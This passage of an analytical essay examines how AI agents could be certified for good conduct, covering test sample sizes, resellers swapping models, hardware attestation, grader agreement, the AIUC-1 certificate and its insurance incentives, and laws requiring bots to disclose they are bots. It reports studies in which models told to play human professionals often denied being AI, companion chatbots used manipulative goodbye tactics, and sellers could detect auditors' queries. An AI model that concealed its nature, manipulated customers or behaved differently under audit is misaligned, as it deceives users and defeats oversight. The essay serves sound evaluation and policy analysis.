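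Instructions can have this effect without mentioning disclosure. Diep asked 16 models how they had acquired their knowledge. With neutral instructions, they acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When the instructions assigned them a human profession, the figure fell to 36% overall, ranging from 60% for a financial adviser to 24% for a neurosurgeon. A certificate for the financial adviser would therefore be weak evidence of how the neurosurgeon behaves, even though both run on the same models. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon, adding one sentence that told the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised disclosure from 23% to 67%.

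A certificate should therefore list the model version, the instructions and the tools, and lapse when any of them changes in a way that could affect conduct. An operator that changes models six times a year and repeats the 300,000 tests each time would spend $180,000 a year at 10 cents a test. A scheme could require fewer tests after a small change, but somebody would have to decide which changes are small. One sentence was enough to reverse the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6.

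#### When the seller swaps the model

The operator may not know that its agent has changed. Many operators rent a model from a seller over the internet and see only the text that comes back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that the seller could secretly use a cheaper model, or redirect requests to a less busy one when demand is high. A dishonest seller could also recognise an auditor's questions and use the right model only for those.

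In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the makers don't sell them. They found 17 such services, which had been used in 187 research papers. They audited 24 model offerings from three of them by comparing the answers with each model's characteristic style. Eleven of the 24 failed this identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when bought from Google and about 37% when bought from the resellers.

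Those resellers are an unusually bad part of the market, and 15 of the 17 had no identifiable company behind them. A failed identity check is evidence that a reseller swapped the model, but not proof. A pass is weak evidence too, because Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether a seller that served the right model during their audit would keep doing so.

A seller can make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this. For each answer x, the auditor calculates how surprising it would be if the named model had written it:

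(−log P(x) − μ) / s

where P(x) is the probability that the named model would write x, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of −log P for answers it really did write. One high score proves nothing, but too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the answers.

Honest sellers' answers also differ, because they run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* tested its method on 26 honest offerings of two models and on six substitute models, using 143,955 responses. Competing methods that allowed for the same honest variation could not detect a seller that used a substitute model for 10% of 200 requests. The method also needs the named model's probabilities. An outsider can calculate these for openly published models, like the two in the study, but often can't get them for others.

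Even when a seller discloses that it swaps one model for another, the swap can confuse a test. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 in the company's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a log but not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they were grading. A certificate for an agent built on such a model would have to cover the substitute too.

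### What hardware attestation can prove

**Hardware attestation** uses a special processor to show which program is running on a machine. Zhang and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy for swapped models. For an agent that runs entirely on one machine, it would work roughly like this:

1. The certifier calculates a digest of the software and model it tested. A digest is a short number that changes if anyone alters the files.
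2. When the agent starts, the processor calculates the digest of whatever it is loading.
3. The shop sends a random number. The processor signs that number together with the digest, using a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The shop checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the digest with the one on the certificate.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. If the digests match and nobody has broken into the chip, the shop knows that the program placing the order is the one the laboratory tested. An ordinary digital signature can't show this, because an operator can use its signing key with any software.

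Attestation confirms which program is running, but not that the program behaves well. An attestation chip in a Volkswagen diesel would have correctly confirmed that the car was running the factory software, including the part that cheated on emissions tests. Attestation lets the results of a good test apply to later orders, but it doesn't improve a bad test.

The attestation also covers only what goes into the digest. If the operator supplies the system prompt after the program has started, the digest stays the same even when the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the user's spending limit. The prompt therefore has to be in the digest. Web pages that the agent reads while shopping can't be included, because nobody knows their contents in advance. If the operator rents its model, its own processor can attest only to the software that sends the requests, so the company that runs the model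 would have to provide a second attestation.

### Rules that graders can agree on

Even with the right agent and a realistic test, someone has to decide whether each answer broke a rule. Disclosure is an easy rule to grade, because an answer either acknowledges that the speaker is an AI or doesn't. Diep checked an AI grader's verdicts on 177 answers by hand and agreed with 168 of them, or 94.9%. A common way to allow for lucky agreement is **Cohen's kappa**:

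κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement here, so κ is about 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The AI grader in *RealityTest* also scored about 0.90 against human labels, on 305 answers.

Even a grader that wrongly reports a failure in only 1% of good answers is too coarse for measuring very low failure rates. It would report about 50 failures in 5,000 tests of a perfect agent, and a person would have to review them. Missed failures do more harm, because nobody reviews the answers the grader passes. If the grader catches only a share s of real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no reported failures rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). If it misses half of them, the limit after 5,000 such tests is 0.12%.

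Applying a rule against manipulating customers takes judgement. Suppose a shop's sales agent tells a customer three times that a discount ends tonight. Graders can check the claim against the shop's records. If it is true, they still have to decide whether repeating it was helpful or put undue pressure on the customer, and reasonable people will disagree.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides the measurement closest to what a conduct mark would need. Three leading AI models were given the full text of OpenAI's published rules for its models and judged whether answers complied. Any two of these graders agreed about 70% of the time, and much of their disagreement came from reading the rules differently. The scenarios deliberately set one value against another, so graders would probably agree more often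 on routine shopping orders. But customers and their agents will sometimes run into conflicts between values, and disputes over a mark are likely to be about those cases.

Other studies compare easier and harder judgements. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three AI graders rated how directly simulated agents headed for their destinations and how easily others manipulated them. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three AI graders rated the severity of an agent's actions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three human experts rated AI answers about mental health. These studies use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that also works for ratings on a scale. It falls below 0 when graders disagree more than chance would predict.

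| What the graders judged | Graders | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of an agent's actions | Three AI models | α = 0.91 | *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* |
| Whether an answer discloses that the speaker is an AI | An AI model compared with people | κ = 0.90 | *RealityTest* |
| How directly an agent pursued its goal | Three AI models | α = 0.65 | *CONSCIENTIA* |
| Compliance with OpenAI's published rules | Three AI models | κ = 0.42 | Zhang and colleagues |
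| How easily others manipulated an agent | The three from *CONSCIENTIA* | α = 0.20 | *CONSCIENTIA* |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers in mental-health answers | Three human experts | α = −0.20 | *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* |

The figures come from different tasks and use two different statistics, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The two rows from *CONSCIENTIA* are the fairest comparison because the same graders rated the same 200 simulated journeys.

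Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. Whenever an agent followed one harmful step with another that made the harm worse, all three graders in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* mistakenly scored only the worst single step. A laboratory that relied on their agreement would have missed every case of escalation.

The largest comparison of graders for manipulative behaviour by an AI is in *CogManip* (2026), where an AI model and human annotators scored 1,680 conversations. The correlation between their scores was 0.459 after adjusting for each annotator's scoring habits, so the AI's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. *CogManip* treats this as support for the AI grader. It may be reasonable to use the grader to compare averages over many conversations, but its score for a single conversation is a poor basis for deciding whether an operator should lose its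 mark.

Adding graders helps when their errors are random, but less when they disagree about the standard itself. The mental-health experts disagreed in this way because they came from different schools of clinical thought. A developer of mental-health tests interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) held many training sessions to bring expert graders closer to agreement, while other developers saw low agreement as a sign that people have different ideas of safety. A certifier could train its graders to agree, but operators might then look for a certifier that had trained its graders to be lenient.

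The writer of a rule against manipulation also has to decide whether it forbids certain tactics or certain effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The frequency of the model's manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often people changed their minds or their behaviour. Results also differed between finance, health and public policy, and between Britain, the United States and India. A laboratory measuring effects would therefore need human participants for each market where the agent works.

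Tactics are easier to grade if the rule names them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined only companion chatbots' replies to users saying goodbye, and checked them for six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. Two graders agreed closely, with an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app. They found at least one of the tactics in an average of 37% of replies across five apps and in none from a sixth. The rule therefore also separated good conduct from bad. A mark for sales agents could list forbidden tactics in the same way, and its graders would probably agree. Operators would then have a reason to look for tactics that the list omits.

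## The certificates now sold for AI agents

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, relies more on lists of safeguards than on lists of forbidden tactics. The operator has to show, for example, that it monitors the agent and has a plan for failures. Testers then try to make the agent misbehave. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in July 2025 and also arranges insurance for agents. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that its chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been the first product hire at Anthropic. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani had led insurance work at the consultancy McKinsey and been chief operating officer of METR, which evaluates AI models. AIUC has since raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026) in *AIUC $40m*.

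### What AIUC-1 requires

The standard has 51 requirements in six domains. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), written by the first audit firm authorised to assess agents against it, describes what each domain covers:

| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Access controls, safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training on customers' data |
| Security | Defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads) |
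| Safety | Outside tests for harmful outputs, human review of flagged ones |
| Reliability | Tests for invented facts and unauthorised use of tools |
| Accountability | Named owners, formal approvals, plans for failures |
| Society | Guardrails against use in cyberattacks or threats to national security |

The coffee shop's worry that an agent will buy something its user has not approved fits best under reliability. Most of these entries require an operator to test for a problem and guard against it. A conduct rule such as "never buy without approval" would be stricter. One requirement, in LatticeFlow AI's paraphrase, is that outside testers look for harmful outputs, including bias and deception, at least every three months.

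Kvist and Dattani explained the standard's design in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview whose host, Nathan Labenz, is an investor in AIUC. They had consulted more than 500 people at companies that use agents and found most topics uncontroversial. Kvist said this was partly because the standard often requires disclosure instead of specifying what an operator must do. A hospital and a retailer can read the same report and reach different decisions. That makes sense for a buyer with a security team, but a shop's software would receive only the mark.

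Universities, industry bodies and companies that build agents also contributed to the standard. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is a technical contributor and holds a certificate. Such companies know which safeguards work, but they gain if the requirements match what they already do.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* notes that AIUC describes the standard as updated every quarter. Frequent updates help it keep up with new attacks, but two agents with the same mark may have met different rules, so a shop would need to know which version each agent met.

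### From application to certificate

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. Combined with the founders' account, the steps are:

1. The applicant and its examiners define which agent the certificate will cover.
2. AIUC compares the operator's policies, technical safeguards and tests with the standard, and lists the gaps.
3. AIUC helps the operator fill them, for example by rewriting a policy or adding a filter that catches invented facts.
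4. AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections, attempts to extract data and other realistic threats.
5. An auditor chosen by the applicant reviews the evidence and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate.

The certificate lasts a year and commits the operator to new technical tests every quarter. Prices range from five to six figures, depending on the product.

Kvist said that up to 25% of certain kinds of attack may succeed against an agent in the first round of testing, and that AIUC often sees such rates fall by 90% after the operator adds safeguards. This helps the operator and its customers, but an attack that worked 25% of the time would still work about 2.5% of the time, and a fraudster who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. AIUC also measures the improvement with attacks from its own collection. Labenz asked about a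 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which human attackers eventually got past every defence. Kvist replied that there was no neat point at which to stop testing, and that the market would determine how much assurance people wanted to pay for.

The quarterly tests are an advantage over an annual certificate. If an operator changes its model at a random moment, the next test is on average about six weeks away. But an operator that changes models six times a year will still run at least two versions that no quarterly test has examined. Buyers also may not see the test results. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest.

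Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also found that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to submit. A vendor with two agents could certify only the safer one and advertise itself as certified. Zeltser tells buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

Scope is especially difficult for platforms. ElevenLabs's technology powers more than three million voice agents, and no examiner could test the instructions of each one. In Diep's experiments, changing a model's assigned profession greatly altered how often it admitted to being an AI, which suggests how much those instructions can matter. AIUC has begun experimenting with certificates that cover a single customer's deployment, which is tested with that customer's own policies. A bank would learn much more from such a certificate about the agent it is about to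 use, but the vendor would have to pay for another examination.

### One company in several roles

A coffee shop that accepted the AIUC-1 mark would be relying mostly on one company:

| Role | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Writing the rules | AIUC, with advice from outsiders and certified companies |
| Helping applicants meet them | AIUC |
| Testing the agent | AIUC |
| Auditing the evidence | A firm the applicant chooses |
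| Accrediting the auditor | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Arranging insurance | AIUC |
| Paying insurance claims | The insurers |

Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, describes AIUC-1 as independently verified, unlike most AI governance frameworks. This is correct in that the operator doesn't certify itself, but AIUC has a commercial interest at nearly every stage, and no outside accreditor checks its work. Zeltser reports that another critic, Zack Korman, argues this combination creates conflicts of interest at every step.

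The clearest conflict of interest is between the third and fourth steps of certification, in which AIUC advises the operator on how to pass and then tests whether it has passed. A failure would reflect badly on AIUC's own advice. Schellman says it only assesses and does no consulting, but it doesn't run the technical tests. Another conflict could arise if Anthropic ever applied for a certificate, because one of its co-founders, Ben Mann, invested in AIUC, and Dattani said that Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer was deeply involved in shaping the standard.

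Operators can choose their auditor, and the same freedom made New York garages lenient. They have some choice now that Sensiba, an accounting and audit firm, and BSI (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*) advertise AIUC-1 services alongside Schellman. A lenient auditor can do only limited damage, because operators can't avoid AIUC's technical tests by switching auditors. The damage is greatest where paperwork counts most. According to Zeltser, documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains, which call for judgement.

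AIUC's founders have an answer to these concerns. Kvist argued that the credit-rating agencies risked only their reputations when they graded bad debts generously, whereas AIUC loses money if agents it certifies cause insured losses. The strength of this argument depends on how much AIUC would lose.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

The insurance comes through Lloyd's of London. AIUC's founders planned for it to be a **managing general agent**, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers. The insurers would provide the capital and pay the claims. They would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so after large losses, Dattani said, "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less". AIUC preferred this to having a balance sheet of its own. Stan's account differs from this plan. He writes that "the certifying body also underwrites the risk", which suggests that AIUC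 pays the claims.

AIUC therefore stands to lose income, while the insurers stand to lose capital. Dattani did not give AIUC's share of the profit. Suppose it is 20%, and that AIUC earns $50,000, after costs, from certifying an agent. If AIUC passes an agent that should have failed, and this adds $100,000 to the insurers' expected claims, AIUC loses $20,000 and the insurers lose $80,000. AIUC is still $30,000 better off that year. It would lose money by passing the agent only if the extra claims exceeded $250,000. In a year when the policies make no profit, AIUC's share is already zero, so further claims cost it nothing directly.

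The larger threat to AIUC is losing its insurers. Kvist said large losses would put the company out of business because insurers would no longer want to work with it. This threat is a version of the one in Strausz's model, where the prospect of future income keeps the certifier honest. It should work better than ordinary reputation in one respect, because a single shop would see only its own bad orders, while insurers see claims from many agents and have the skill and motive to notice a pattern.

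Insurers might not notice for some time, though. Dattani recalled that disputes over whether ordinary policies covered computer failures took years to go through the courts in the 2000s. AI's record of losses is short, so AIUC expects insurers to use its test results in their pricing models instead. An insurer that does so has no separate evidence that the tests were too easy, and would find out from the claims, perhaps after AIUC had certified many more agents.

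To speed this up, Dattani proposed policies that pay an agreed sum, such as $1 million, as soon as records show that the agent behaved outside its limits, without waiting for a lawsuit. Such payments would expose weak certificates quickly where the limit is clear, as with a $200 spending cap. They would be much harder to arrange for manipulation, because even graders disagree about it.

AIUC also has no stake in claims when a certified operator buys no insurance. Stan writes that the customers of certified agents have cover, but the founders treated certificates and policies as separate products. Kvist said only that many of the same companies wanted both, and Dattani thought low-risk agents might need testing but no insurance. ElevenLabs said it was the first company with a live policy backed by AIUC-1. A buyer who relies on AIUC's argument about incentives should therefore ask whether the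 agent is insured, for how much, and what the policy excludes.

#### Harm to outsiders

Insurance Journal (2025) describes the product as liability cover for AI vendors and their customers in case an agent fails. Goldman's examples are a sales agent that exposes personal information and a financial assistant that misquotes tax rules. Liability cover generally pays what the insured party owes to others. People outside the contract can benefit only after showing that the vendor or its customer is liable, and Stan notes that the law on who is liable for an agent's actions is unsettled.

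The coffee shop is an outsider of this kind when someone else's agent places an order with it. Suppose a purchasing agent places 100,000 orders a year, 1% of them without approval, and each unapproved order costs a shop $60. The shops lose $60,000 a year between them, but there are hundreds of shops. None of them is likely to sue over a few bad orders, so the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to raise the premium. A single leak of a large company's customer data could cost less and still produce a claim. Insurance gives AIUC and its insurers a reason to prevent harm that leads to claims, but a shop wants a conduct mark to cover much more than that.

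LawAI lists several tools insurers use to enforce care: requiring safety standards as a condition of cover, lowering premiums for safer practices, conducting audits and refusing to pay some claims. Reinsurance News reports that AIUC ties the cost and availability of insurance to audit results. An operator that risks losing its cover if it secretly changes the certified model has a good reason not to change it. But if the operator changes the model anyway and the insurer refuses the claim, anyone harmed must try to recover the money from the operator.

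### Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance

Several lawmakers want private examiners, overseen by governments, to check AI developers, mainly those that build the most powerful models. Under the leading proposals, the state would set safety goals and license **independent verification organisations**, which would compete to certify that developers meet those goals. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials and can update their methods faster than a legislature can change the law.

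*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes recent US legislation on outside verification of AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards.

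Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, who would compete to be lenient. The state could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but it would need enough expertise to recognise one, and its lack of expertise was the main reason for using private verifiers. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial reply, since the state there could catch false readings by repeating a sample of them, without designing every audit itself. Repeating a test is much easier than inventing one, though for AI it still requires skilled staff and access to the same model.

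A legal shield makes the problem worse because it can raise the value of the certificate while lowering the cost of cheating. In the earlier example, where complying cost $30,000 and the penalty was $500,000, a mark stayed honest up to a value of about $61,000. If $300,000 of that penalty came from lawsuits, and the shield blocked them even when the certificate was undeserved, the ceiling would fall to about $28,000. That is less than the cost of complying, so any mark valuable enough to attract honest firms would also attract firms that could not comply. Connecticut's version carries less of this risk because a certificate there helps a company in court without fully shielding it.

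Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, and the insurers would assess each developer or hire specialists to do it. Insurers would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose customers if they charged too much. Developers with dangerous or opaque systems would pay more. Insurance would also address the problem that a small firm may have too little money to pay an ordinary penalty, because a risky firm would be charged in advance, provided the insurer could tell that it was risky.

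Weil and AIUC both cite Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, as a precedent. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest information about a new danger, electricity, and lost money when the laboratory made mistakes. AIUC's certificate income comes from developers, so UL's early history supports Weil's proposal better than it supports AIUC's current business. Manufacturers pay UL today, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt. An agent, however, can harm a company that neither bought it nor agreed to deal with it.

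Weil's case has limits, most of which the essay acknowledges. If a catastrophe is too large for an insurer to cover, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so Weil would keep public oversight of extreme risks and make insurers disclose their assessments. Because full insurance could make a developer careless, the plan also makes the developer bear part of each loss. Dattani shares Weil's dislike of legal shields that let companies create risk without answering for it, even though AIUC has an interest in private certification.

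The hardest practical problem is whether insurers can price the risk. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers' exposure to agents is largely unpriced and that exclusions are growing. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that they can charge more where they are unsure. But a premium raised for uncertainty would hurt careful developers as much as careless ones until someone could tell them apart. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends licensed verifiers to supply the information insurers lack. Insurance and verification can work together if the insurer, not the developer, hires the verifier.

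### Management certificates and registries

An operator may also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how the operator manages AI. An outside accreditor can check the bodies that issue these certificates. AIUC-1's examiners have no such outside check, but they test the particular agent by attacking it, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both certificates.

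The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that gave input to AIUC-1, runs the public STAR Registry and lets certified companies add AIUC-1 to their entries. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a company that sells AI coaching for sales staff, describes the quarterly attacks and annual review behind AIUC-1. The listing makes a copied certificate easier to detect, but it refers to AIUC's own examination, so the certificate and the listing are one piece of evidence for a buyer, not two.

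### Whether buyers respond

Companies seek these certificates because they expect them to help with sales. Lovable, which lets people build software by describing it to an AI, obtained AIUC-1 in August 2026, and Stan presents the move as aimed at corporate purchasing departments. Labenz recalled asking Andrew Lee, who founded an AI agent start-up, whether he would like insurance. Lee's agents had caused little trouble, but he said yes, if only to show the policy to prospective customers.

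These accounts explain why V might be high, but they come from sellers, and an investor in AIUC relayed one of them. Zeltser is more cautious, and says the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1 would be buyers asking for it. Investors might be receptive to a mark. In the survey of venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, only 14% rated their ability to assess risk as good. People who can't judge a product themselves have more reason to rely on someone else's judgement, but are less able to notice when it is wrong.

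Older schemes provide better evidence of how buyers behave. Some buyers act on a mark without checking it, like the company that tried to order from one of the GAO's fake Energy Star manufacturers. Others ask for the evidence behind it, as the customers of Delve's client did. A vendor could measure the effect of an agent certificate by showing the mark to a random half of its prospective customers and comparing how many in each half signed contracts. Varying the certificate's scope as well would test whether buyers notice when it covers a different agent from the one on sale.

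Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm may be put at a disadvantage by publishing its system's weaknesses, because the list helps regulators, opposing lawyers and competitors, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids this. Sending an AIUC-1 report only to prospective customers removes some of the disadvantage, but a shop that receives an order from the agent, with no contract of its own, may never see the results.

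### When the assessed company controls the evidence

Even a critical outside examiner can depend on the company it examines. Suppose an examiner studies the internal records of an agent's operator and concludes that the agent makes more unapproved purchases than the operator has admitted. The operator lets the examiner publish this conclusion but redacts the most informative records because they could help competitors.

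The operator may have a sound reason for withholding the records, and buyers still learn the unwelcome conclusion. But buyers can't repeat the examiner's reasoning without those records, so they have to trust the examiner's judgement instead of the operator's. The examiner needs the operator's consent to see such records again, and an operator that disliked the report could decline the next examination.

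The owner of a mark could require operators to give examiners access to an agent's instructions, order records and servers as a condition of certification, and decide in advance what operators may redact. It could also let a second examiner, not chosen by the operator, read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it supports the first examiner's conclusion.

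## Laws that require a bot to say it is a bot

An operator that can withhold records from an examiner can also hide that its agent is an AI. Disclosure laws try to prevent this. A disclosure label usually loses a firm business, because some people buy less from a bot or refuse to deal with it. A firm that cheats therefore leaves the label off, so that its bot looks like a person to customers, whereas cheating on other marks means displaying one the firm hasn't earned.

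Let L be what an operator loses by disclosing, q the chance that someone identifies its unlabelled bot and takes action, and F the penalty. An operator that cares only about money will disclose if

qF ≥ L

The stay-out condition for a conduct mark also included f, the cost of faking compliance. That term drops out here because leaving out the sentence that says a bot is a bot costs nothing.

### What operators lose by disclosing

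L can be large. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots identified themselves before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

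The customers thought the disclosed bot knew less and had less empathy, although it was just as competent. Luo and colleagues found that the loss was smaller when customers had experience with AI or when the bot disclosed later in the call. The effect of timing is a problem for lawmakers, because the seller gains by delaying the disclosure until it is least useful to the customer.

Disclosure can also reduce cooperation. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated game with a partner and told them, truthfully or falsely, whether it was a human or a bot. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. Players did not get over their initial bias against bots, even after the bot had repeatedly cooperated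 with them.

Both experiments are from 2019, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. More recent work tests a different kind of disclosure, in which people admit to using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that these people are trusted less, whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory, and however they word it. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The loss persisted among people who used AI often, so familiarity alone is less likely to remove it.

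In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers add that being exposed later seems to damage trust even more than disclosing. The risk of exposure therefore encourages disclosure only if exposure is likely enough. If a designer loses 20 points of trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed, disclosing preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is above two thirds.

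Some disclosures may do no harm. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of how much detail news articles give about their use of AI, describes a trade-off between readers' wish for more transparency and their trust in the article, but found that not every disclosure led to it. A lawmaker can therefore affect L through the wording and detail a law requires, though a short label on a news story is very different from a sales call.

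### California's 2019 law

California's law on bots took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first of its kind in the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). It is much narrower than its reputation. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law by using a bot online with someone in California only if all of the following are true:

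- The person intends to mislead the other party about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to deceive the other party knowingly about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Anyone who discloses that a bot is a bot is not liable under the section. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people, but the section doesn't specify when it must be made.

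Suppose the coffee shop's sales chatbot, Anna, pretends to be human and tells customers that a discount ends tonight. If the discount does end tonight, the shop has probably not broken this law, because Anna has deceived customers about its identity but not about the content of its message. If the shop made up the deadline, it may have broken the law, though a prosecutor would have to prove the shop's intent. The law is also unlikely to cover a purchasing agent that hides from the shop that it is a bot but places a genuine order.

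Section 17941 contains no penalty, but state and local government lawyers can use California's general law on unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That may be enough to make disclosure more profitable than hiding the bot. Suppose an undisclosed sales bot makes ten sales per 1,000 calls and earns $50 on each. Luo and colleagues' result implies that with disclosure the operator would lose about eight of those sales, worth $400, or 40 cents a call. If every call counted as a violation and drew the full $2,500, disclosure would be more profitable as long as officials penalised more than about one call in 6,000. They may not reach that rate, because a customer who has been fooled has no reason to complain.

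AB 410, a 2025 bill, would have replaced this law with a broader one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* describes several bots that posed as people. One, a customer service bot sold by Bland AI, agreed to call a patient for a dermatology office without revealing that it was an AI. The committee's discussion mentions no case brought under the existing law.

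The committee's proposed amendments would have removed the need to prove intent. Anyone using a bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human would have had to ensure that it said it was a bot when it first communicated, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead. The amendments would also have exempted bots under human oversight, let the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the law, and added civil penalties. The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

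California has a stricter rule for automated telephone calls. Before the recording plays, a live person must explain what the call is about, give the business's name, address and phone number, and ask whether the listener agrees to hear the message. The person must also say if the message uses an artificial voice. The listener therefore learns who is responsible for the call as well as whether the voice is artificial.

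### Later laws

Most later laws don't require proof that anyone meant to deceive. They differ mainly in when the duty begins.

| Law | Who must disclose, and when | Main limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2024, amended 2025 | A business using generative AI with a consumer, if the consumer clearly asks; licensed professions must disclose unprompted in high-risk interactions | No general duty to disclose first | Up to $2,500 per violation |
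| Maine, 2025 | Anyone using a chatbot in trade with consumers | Only if a reasonable consumer could take it for a human | Those for unfair trade practices |
| New York, 2025 | Operators of AI companions, at the start and at least every three hours | Excludes ordinary customer service bots | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots, if a reasonable person could be misled; known minors get a reminder every three hours | Excludes ordinary customer service bots | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
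| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must design systems that talk to people so that people know by the first interaction | Not if it is obvious; some police uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China, 2025 labelling measures | Providers label AI-generated content visibly and in its metadata; platforms check for the metadata | Users can ask for content without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it | Those in existing laws |

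Utah's rule applies when a person clearly asks whether they are dealing with a bot, but most replies in the RealityTest survey did not include a direct question about this. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is married is trying to find out if it is a bot, but the question may not be clear enough for Utah's law.

The companion chatbot laws of New York and California would not apply to Anna, which only sells coffee machines. Maine's law would apply if customers could mistake Anna for a person, and so would Article 50 of the AI Act, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 50 places the duty to disclose on the provider, the company that develops the system, so a shop that rents its chatbot gets one with disclosure built in. The related code of practice covers the marking of AI-generated text, images and sound, not conversations. Article 50 is also separate from the CE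 mark, which covers only high-risk systems.

These laws protect people from mistaking a bot for a human. When a purchasing agent sends an order to the coffee shop's software, no human is there to be misled, so Article 50's rule on conversations doesn't give the shop a right to know that the buyer is an AI.

China's measures are the only ones in the table with a procedure for missing labels. If a platform finds an AI marker in a file's metadata, it labels the content as AI-generated. If it finds no marker but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, it labels it as possibly AI-generated. If it has neither but detects traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated. Readers therefore rely partly on the platform's detector, rather than entirely on the honesty of whoever posted the content.

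In the United States, federal action could override the state laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules. Displacing a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, because an executive order can't repeal one.

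### What a missing label means

If only some bots disclose, people have to decide what to make of an account with no label. Let b be the share of accounts that are bots and d the share of those bots that disclose. If no human carries the label, an unlabelled account is a bot with probability

b(1 − d) / (1 − bd)

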